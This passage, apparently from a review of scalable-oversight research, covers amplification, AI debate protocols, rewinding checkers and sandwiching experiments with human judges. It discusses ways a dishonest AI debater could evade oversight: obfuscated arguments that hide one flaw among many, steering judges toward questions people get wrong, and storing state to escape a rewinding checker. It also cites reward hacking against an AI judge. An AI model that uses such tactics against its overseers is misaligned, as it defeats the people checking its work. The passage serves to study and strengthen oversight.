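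Yudkowsky also argues that amplification can't take a group beyond what its members would eventually reach by themselves. A program that plays the board game Go can improve by practising against itself because the rules determine who won, but a group that consults only its own opinions has no comparable way to check its answers. If its members would never arrive at the truth however long they deliberated, adding more people like them won't help.

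In the MIRI exchange, Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expects that even people who each have little time would eventually converge on answers that are good enough, but he offers no demonstration for the one-day workers. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far thinking can be divided, and he proposes to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expect different results and running the experiment.

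A fair test would take something that a person needs months to learn and give it to people who have a day each. Ought's two experiments used much shorter tasks. In one, a programmer working alone could have solved a relay problem in at most an hour and a half, and in the other, anyone could have read the film review in a few minutes.

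## Debate between AI systems, and how much error in the judge it can tolerate

A tree of small judgements can be far too large to carry out, even when every question in it is easy. In Ought's thought experiment with helpers who each work for 15 minutes, one answer could take 250,000 hours. Debate is a way to get the tree's answer while a person checks only one path through it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

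### One path through the tree

Suppose a judge asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, it concedes and Bob wins. Alice would also lose if it switched to Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough objection to its first answer, Alaska.

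The judge may have felt sure of Bali after the first two answers and sure of Alaska after the third statement. Neither impression counted, because the debate continues until one side sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The judge also never had to compare beaches or temperatures. If beaches had been Alice's best argument, Alice would have used it, so the line of argument the debaters chose is evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, a weak Go player who cannot assess any move in a professional game can still count the score at the end.

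Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes below a million. More generally, Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

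The judge can decide a debate after reading only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved that if a circuit of s logic gates can answer a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. A judge who misreads 1% of bits would misread at least one of the 23 in about a fifth of debates. But with so few bits, three people can read each one and vote, which cuts the share of debates with a misread bit to 0.7% if their errors are independent.

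Debate also helps when an answer depends on two distant passages, such as clauses 4 and 97 of the supply contract, because a debater that has read the whole contract can show the judge both. These benefits depend on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

### Flaws that neither side can find

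The 2018 result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake, but real debaters sometimes can't find it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on trials in which people debated physics problems. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, but the honest debater could not find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

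Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. Alice claims the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Bob knows at least one of these statements is false. To say reliably which one, round after round, he would have to factor the number, and no efficient way to do that is publicly known. Bob can appeal to the proof that the test works, but Alice can reply that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere too.

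A judge might see through this example, since checking a proof is plainly easier than factoring. Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Alice then defends each assertion with two more of the same kind. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob guesses which assertion to challenge at each level, it finds the false one in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge examines a true statement and decides for Alice.

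The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for two physics problems, and each had around 30 steps before it was half complete. At the end points, the two debaters' estimates were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Given Panko's error rates, people are unlikely to manage that.

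Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if checking its steps at random would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this when the argument is short, or when it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that iterated amplification probably has the same weakness.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one system writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check, and the other points to a step it thinks is wrong. The honest side then needs only modest computing power, and people check a fixed number of steps however long the argument is. The method allows for judges who disagree. For example, a debater might claim that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If the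 opponent objects, close to three-quarters of human raters must find one. The method tolerates random error as long as small changes in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. It doesn't protect against a mistake that most people share, because it treats what people usually say as the truth. Writing out the whole argument can also be impractical, because reasoning that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when every step has to make sense to a person, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

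### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, divides its claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part whose estimate looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen part, and in the last round a person answers a question directly. Alice earns a small reward at the start if Bob rates the main claim as Alice does. After that, Alice earns points only by predicting whether Bob's estimates will prove too high or too low compared with Bob's next estimates or the person's answer.

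Suppose Alice hides one false statement among ten, and neither side knows which it is. Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each statement is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true statement, for which Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw among ten more statements in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about one point, so Alice gains almost nothing. Bob lost under the old rules if it couldn't find the false statement, but now Alice has to find an error in Bob's estimates.

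This makes life harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can also resist a true claim by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. Alice therefore needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, even if the changes are coordinated. (Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is, and no longer stands for a correlation.)

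Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the claim requires changing 17 of those 66 findings. If someone picks the 17 at random, each finding has about a 26% chance of being changed, but the claim is always overturned, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies find that the drug works, changing one is enough, and ρ is 50.

The supply contract is a bad case by this measure. The claim that none of its 120 clauses lets the supplier raise prices is false if even one of them does, so ρ is 120. The claim that an AI system's plan contains no dangerous step has the same form. Unless Alice has a more stable argument for such a claim, it will lose on average even when the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for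 them are unstable.

Stability also determines how many debates training requires. With d levels of splitting, developers need roughly ρ^d debates before they can tell from the scores whether Alice is honest. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and about 25 billion when ρ is 120.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol may still give the wrong verdict on some of them. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists for any given Alice, but the procedure that constructs this Bob requires the right answers, so nobody can run it in practice. The computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split. The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained a mistake, and a July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability.

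Early experiments with trained models have had mixed results. On mathematics tasks with an AI judge, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that when a single model was trained on the judge's scores, those scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the prover-estimator game with trained language models. They describe the outcome as misaligned incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

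#### Picking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes several of these limits. Alice labels every part of its argument true or false. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, with weights that depend on how the conclusion follows from the parts, and the debate continues on that part.

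If Alice is wrong about the drug and most studies do not support it, then at least 17 of the 66 studies she counts as favourable are not. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick from the 66 finds one at least a quarter of the time. In general, his chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ at each level, and so at least 1/ρ^d over d levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, about 3,000 repetitions expose a lie 95% of the time. This holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

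Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about the answers only by asking people. By their formula, a checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time must have people read at least 96 of the contract's 120 clauses. This bound assumes that Bob has no knowledge of its own about which clause is bad. If Bob can spot the clause by itself, as a capable AI system reading a contract often could, people need to read only that one clause. Debate therefore saves most of the human work when the opponent can find the flaw, or when the argument is so stable that a lie requires many flaws.

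### When the judge is wrong

These proofs all assume that the human answer at the end of the path is correct. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate left open whether debate could still work if the judge was wrong on some limited set of questions. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote that paper, proposed a partial answer in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025).

Irving calls the human judge H and the full tree of questions M. M is impractical to run, so debate serves as a shortcut to its answer. The shortcut is useful only if M would give a safe answer with fallible people in it. To avoid systematic errors, M would have to reach its conclusion through different questions. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement. Designers are more likely to have a simpler tree that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones.

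To make up the difference, Irving adds an assumption about people. H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution µ, and nobody knows which questions those are. (From here on, ε is an assumed largest share of wrong answers, and µ says how often each question comes up.)

The protocol then allows for the worst case. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose any rule, R, that rejects at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from µ and accepts the rest. Whenever the judge gets a rejected question during the debate, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

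If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for its claim survives errors on any such fraction of the questions. This blocks false claims because Bob can reject exactly the questions that people get wrong and fill in the right answers, which defeats any argument that relies on human error. But Bob can also defeat true claims by overwriting answers that people get right.

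Suppose µ covers only the 120 questions about the contract, one for each clause, and ε is 2%. Bob may change two answers, and he needs to change only one to defeat the claim that no clause allows a price rise. If µ covers the 99 drug studies instead, Bob may change one answer but would need to change 17 to defeat the claim based on them. So, as in prover-estimator debate, claims survive when they have much more evidence than they need.

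It is less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then use only rules that it can compute efficiently, and human mistakes may not follow any such rule. Irving expects that a useful result will still hold, but isn't confident. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley objected that a single error rate is too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Manipulation is the most problematic of these for debate, because debaters might be able to cause mistakes on questions that people would normally get right.

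#### Which questions count

The restriction on Bob depends on µ, and Irving describes two very different candidates for µ. One is the natural distribution, the questions that people normally meet. The other is the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge at the end of their debates.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. A debater that benefits from human mistakes will learn to steer towards the questions people get wrong, and these may come to make up most of what the judge has to answer. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate in debates. Christiano's search for attacks among simple random questions has a similar limit, since a trained debater may be far better than chance at finding the rare questions that people get wrong.

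Both choices of µ cause problems. If the rule measures Bob's allowance against the induced distribution, people may be wrong on much more than a fraction ε of those questions, and Bob can't correct all their mistakes. If it uses the natural distribution, the assumption about people is more plausible, but Bob's allowance may be big enough to defeat almost anything.

Wei Dai raised this second difficulty with an analogy in which the human judge is replaced by a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a given computer program will eventually stop. The debaters argue about whether one program, T, stops, and µ gives all programs equal weight. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to T, so Bob can reject the oracle's answers about all of those. Alice can then win only by settling the question without the oracle. The same could happen with a human judge.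 If µ covers a million ordinary questions and ε is 1%, Bob may change 10,000 answers, which could easily include all 120 about the contract.

Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and pointed out that it assumes Bob chooses the rule after seeing the question. Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε, but in the more detailed version of the protocol, Bob does seem to see the question first. If Bob had to choose earlier, it couldn't aim at a particular claim. But it might then use up its allowance on other questions and leave in place the mistakes that a false claim relies on.

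Developers can always learn the induced distribution by observing which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. Under either distribution, it is still an assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions.

#### Keeping the rule in a saved copy

Bob's rule has to assign yes or no to every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano had used against ambiguous statements. They proposed saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy can't adjust its answer to fit later developments in the debate.

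Irving's version stores the whole rule in such a copy.

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Asking Cliff whether to reject a question takes the place of looking it up in R.
3. The system asks Cliff about a sample of questions from µ, to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

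Cliff returns to its saved state after every question, so the rule can't shift during the debate. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff would output. The check in step 3 needs no human judgement, because Cliff outputs only whether it would reject a question, not what the right answer is. But the check requires knowing µ well enough to draw questions from it.

The unsolved problem is how much Cliff has to work out in advance. Before the debate begins, Cliff must be ready to accept or reject any question that might come up anywhere in the tree, and within a fixed allowance, which could be very hard. Irving suggests that Cliff might be built gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how. Bob can't simply divide its allowance among the branches, because different branches can ask overlapping questions. For example, if two branches of the contract debate both depend on the definition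 in clause 4, Cliff has to treat that definition the same way in both.

### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Two papers from 2026 drop the second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth, and that both conditions may fail in practice. In their method, a single untrusted system carries out a long computation that depends on many human judgements, then has to convince a checker who can ask people for only a few of those judgements.

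Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers it uses change. The system must then misreport more than that fraction of the answers to produce a false result. If ε is 1%, a checker who asks people 300 randomly chosen questions from the computation has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false report. Much of the technical work goes into proving that the system chose its questions correctly and can't change its reports once it knows which ones the checker will examine. Without robustness, no such method can work for every computation, because the result may depend on every answer, and the checker would then have to verify them all.

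*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method much like Cliff that reduces the work of checking. The checker saves the AI system's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking another. The system can't adjust one answer to match another because it has no memory of the earlier questions. The number of human judgements needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε. In a test with an image-recognition program in place of the human, the checker typically asked about 76 questions, while the largest computation used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the system can store information where the checker doesn't reset it.

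Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer would mean little. They suggest that designers could often achieve it by asking several people and taking the majority. That doesn't work for the contract. If three people read each of the 120 clauses, changing two of the 360 answers still reverses the conclusion when both are about the same clause, and two in 360 is an even smaller fraction than one in 120.

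Both papers measure ε over the questions that arise in the computation. This avoids Dai's objection, because nobody can concentrate the errors allowed across all the world's questions in a single contract. But it assumes more about people, who must be right on nearly all the questions that matter to each problem. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee that, since misleading questions may cluster in the hardest problems. The margin also has to cover both people's own mistakes and any false reports the checker misses. Systematic human error therefore remains an open problem for these methods and for debate, and the July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper still lists it as an area for improvement.

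## Measuring error on questions with known answers

In debate theory, the share of questions people get wrong is an assumption. Experimenters can measure it only on questions with known answers, and suitable ones are hard to find. The questions must be too hard for ordinary people to answer unaided, because otherwise the test shows nothing about amplification, but experts must be able to answer them so that there are correct answers to score against.

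*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing a task at which an AI model is already more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts would try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who would judge the result at the end. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training and no access to medical texts would try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

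The company with the supply contract could test its readers this way, using contract lawyers as the experts.

1. Choose contracts on which the lawyers agree and ordinary readers do badly. The AI must also get some of them wrong, or the readers will have nothing to catch.
2. Hide the lawyers' answers until the end. If readers learn the right answer after each contract, they find out which methods work, and nobody will tell them that in real use.
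3. Ask each reader for an answer and a level of confidence before giving any help.
4. Run the amplified system and record its answers and confidence.
5. Put the same questions to the AI alone, and to readers who get only simple forms of help.
6. Mark everything against the lawyers' answers.

Step 5 is needed to interpret the result. Suppose readers score 60% alone and 80% with the amplified system. If the AI scores 85% by itself, the company would have done better to use the AI alone.

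Many experiments use a baseline called consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single AI argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the AI is therefore right only half the time, which makes the baseline fairly easy to beat. In ordinary use, an AI gives its own answer, which is usually right. In open consultancy, the judge likewise sees the AI's own answer and its reasons, so a judge who always agrees scores the same as the AI.

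The term comes from Roger (2024), who meant a tougher version in which training rewards the AI for convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) dropped the training. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also uses the version without training, and notes that even that version is difficult to beat reliably.

Other baselines help identify which part of a procedure produces the benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a "double consultancy", in which two AI experts each write their arguments without reading the other's. Comparing this with a debate separates the benefit of the exchange from that of a second opinion. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), some judges see only a proposed answer and a critic's first objection, which separates the value of that objection from the value of later speeches.

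### The first sandwiching experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first trial of Cotra's idea at the AI company Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with a language model that was often wrong. One set of questions came from specialist exams. The other was about short stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

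| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% right | 49% right |
| People alone, votes pooled | 66% | 50% |
| AI alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| People with the AI, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. They had worked out sensible tactics for questioning it. On the exam questions, some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Some asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation in between, to see whether the AI contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

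The experiment was small and departed from the design in two ways. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, and Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants in each set because that person did better unaided than the AI. Sandwiching requires judges who need help, but removing the most able people also makes it harder to see cases where help is useless. The researchers did not think their results justified relying on the method for more capable systems. Participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible and false statements because they knew too little to check them.

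#### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues later reviewed the conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. People may often have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. Cross-examining the model was not associated with catching its mistakes. Participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when participants had sent none.

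We can roughly calculate the score that would give them. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, which was the participants' unaided score. The model also scored 57% when asked plainly. If the person takes the model's answer on every question they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, they will score 76%. The participants scored 75%. The calculation is generous because it assumes that people know exactly what they know and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the others. But it shows that a person can beat both the model and their own unaided score without detecting any errors in the model's reasoning.

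The gain in this calculation comes entirely from things the person knows and the AI doesn't. If the AI knows everything the person knows, the same strategy scores no better than the AI.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even if people were checking carefully. The explanation also doesn't fit the story questions, where conversation length made no difference and people could hardly have known the answers beforehand. The ten-point gain over the AI on those questions may well reflect real checking, since participants could search the text for the passages the AI mentioned.

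### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments in which participants would know few of the answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people it assisted were right 69% of the time. People who first read the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's score. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), reading both arguments did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

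The main experiment gave people far more time. In it, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and specialists wrote or checked the questions so that nobody could find the solution by searching for the wording.

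Participants first moved a slider to show which answer they thought more likely, and by how much. They then read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its claims. Everyone could revise their estimate before spending about 20 minutes researching online, without using AI, and giving a final estimate. At that rate, each person did about 16 hours of research in total.

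GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than someone would have done by agreeing with GPT-4 every time and doing no research. Among the first 67 people to finish, the group with research questions did slightly worse, but among the remaining 39 there was no difference.

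After doing their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even on the twelve questions it got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the ones it got right, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

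Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the increase in confidence could happen without bias. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident and finds nothing should then be 81% confident. That is the correct response to weak evidence, but it also raises confidence in the wrong answers that the research missed. The experiment can't show how much of the increase came from bias and how much from reasonable inference. Either way, the effect on an overseer is the same.

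The research questions were also often unhelpful. For each answer that GPT-4 got wrong, a specialist judged that an average of 39% of the six research questions would probably lead a layperson towards the truth. Many would have taken far longer than 20 minutes to pursue properly. Recchia and colleagues say their results apply to simple forms of help, two-option questions and lay judges, and provide little evidence about oversight methods in general. They did not test debates with several rounds. Expert judges, or questions that are easier to check, might have given a different result.

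### What a single accuracy figure hides

An overall score mixes two different things, how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they reject its wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability a, and people are right with probability q₁ when it is right and q₀ when it is wrong, then

overall accuracy = a·q₁ + (1−a)·q₀.

The better the AI, the less q₀ affects the total. Someone who always agrees with an AI that is right 99% of the time will score 99% and catch none of its errors.

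The two parts can move in opposite directions, as they did when Shi and colleagues showed raters Sonnet's answers and when Gemini split up the questions for them. With Gemini's help, the raters' overall accuracy rose by two percentage points to 64.5%, but on questions Gemini answered wrongly it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans (84.9%, down from 89.7%) and more of the safe ones, which is a bad trade if missing a dangerous plan does more harm than a false alarm.

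In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on fact-checking research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) explains how to interpret the two numbers. People trust the AI too much if they do worse with help than without it when the AI is wrong. They trust it too little if they still reject some of its right answers. Both problems can occur in the same experiment, and the average won't show either.

Questions with known answers can also test judges' confidence. Judges are well calibrated if, for example, they are right on about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. An organisation can then act on the confident answers and send the others to an expert. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% with the AI's help, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When their pooled vote indicated 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of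 the time, so an organisation relying on those answers would get about 19 errors in a hundred instead of the one it expected.

#### Few questions, many people

The number of questions often limits an experiment's precision more than the number of judges does. In the statistical model that Recchia and colleagues fitted to their data, questions varied about three times as much as judges did. With 48 questions and roughly 100 judges, the choice of questions contributes over four times as much uncertainty to the average result as the choice of judges.

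This matters a great deal for estimating an error rate that applies beyond these questions, but less for comparing the two groups, because both answered the same ones. Getting 36 out of 48 right is compatible with a true accuracy between about 61% and 85% on questions of that kind. The experiment's evidence about how people respond to wrong answers comes from only twelve questions, however many people answered them. An analysis should therefore treat both the people and the questions as samples, as Recchia and colleagues did in their secondary analysis.

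#### Errors in the key

The experts' answers can be wrong too. Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if at least 90% of its answers were correct, a realistic standard but a loose one for measuring rare errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of two-option questions, and its errors are independent of the judges' errors. A system that is wrong 5% of the time will then appear to be wrong 14% of the time, and one that is wrong 2% of the time will appear to be wrong 11.6% of the time. The second system makes less than half as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is only about a sixth lower.

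Errors that the experts share with the amplified system are worse, because they don't show up at all. The same problem arose when Zhuge and colleagues' evaluators wrote their own key. A second group of experts who haven't seen the first group's answers can estimate how often a key is wrong, but not how often both groups make the same error.

Checking may also remove many items. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine several collections of worked solutions. The specialists marked 222 of 319 adversarially selected medical items as unambiguous and ready to use. Leaving out the doubtful items makes the answer key more trustworthy, but the remaining questions are no longer typical of medicine, where doubtful cases are common.

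### Debates before human and model judges

Most experiments on debate have used questions with known answers, and their results depend heavily on what the judge could not see. In the earliest, in 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about stories. A year later, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge altogether. When the debaters were people, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single consultant, but the study found no benefit with AI debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors with a single consultant in that study to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

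In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from using AI debaters on the same kind of question. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the arguments and some quotations, which software had marked as genuine or unverified.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
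|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% right | 48% right |
| One consultant, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. This made AI judges more accurate with debaters, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate with consultants. The result is some of the best evidence that arguing for the truth can be an advantage in debate, though it comes from one kind of question.

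The researchers also read every case that a human judge got wrong. In two-thirds of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. The judge's inattention contributed to a quarter of the failures. In consultancies, judges usually failed because they couldn't get a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to reveal the evidence against it. Letting judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

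#### What pooling the judges added

Several people judged each question, so Khan and colleagues could test what would have happened if they had voted. Weighting up to six votes per question by confidence raised the accuracy of debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If six judges each erred independently 12% of the time, a simple majority vote would be wrong about 1.4% of the time, with ties settled at random. The weighted votes were wrong 2% to 5% of the time. The judges evidently shared some mistakes, but far fewer than the forecasters in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. The researchers couldn't tell whether pooling mainly cancelled out the judges' own mistakes or the weak performances of some honest debaters.

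These figures are excellent for 2024, but the test had only 47 questions, so a 2% error rate is about one wrong answer. The researchers also chose questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. A panel that is nearly always right on such questions may do much worse on ambiguous ones.

#### When the judge can see as much as the debaters

When the story is hidden from the judge, the debaters can share their advantage by quoting the story. A future AI system's advantage may instead be better reasoning, which it can't share through quotation. Khan and colleagues found that debate did not help when a weaker model judged stronger ones on exam questions without any hidden text. Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on a wide range of tasks in 2024 and similarly found that, when the debaters had no private information, debate did not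 consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues added in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The largest recent test with people also removed the hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject, to see whether debate corrected or misled people.

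Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their judgements.

The improvement was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less conclusive. The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. A final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than flipping a coin, so although these judges improved, their answers were still unreliable.

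Voting helped again, and group decisions that combined individual judgements, weighted by confidence, were 45.8% accurate before the debate and 65.3% accurate after it. Once people had read the debate, they gained nothing further from discussing it with one another. Discussion did help with the logic puzzles of Trouche and colleagues, perhaps because those puzzles, unlike the debate topics, had a short proof that one person could show the others.

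Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right, but it was far from sufficient. After a debate, judges were at least 85% confident in only 28% of judgements, and 75% of those were right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of judgements, and 94% of those were right. A confidence threshold therefore can't be carried over from one kind of question to another.

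AI judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve results. In seven-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a correct minority switched to the majority's answer about twice as often as an incorrect one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that copies of one model count for little more than a single judge.

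Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant an answer to defend, as most earlier experiments had done. Before that study, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading AI model as the consultant, and the new experiment doesn't provide one. People who watch debates may be more accurate than people who face a consultant that is wrong half the time, but no more accurate than people who just believe a good model.

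### Planting the errors

Experimenters can avoid much of the trouble with answer keys by inserting an error into sound work and checking whether reviewers find it. They then know the error is there, even if the work is so complicated that experts might disagree about the rest of it. They also need to include sound work with no inserted error, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

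*Looks Fine to Me*, the study in which people were often confident about code with hidden defects, was a test of this kind. Each participant did six short Python tasks: two with correct code, two with code that visibly failed the automatic checks, and two with a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

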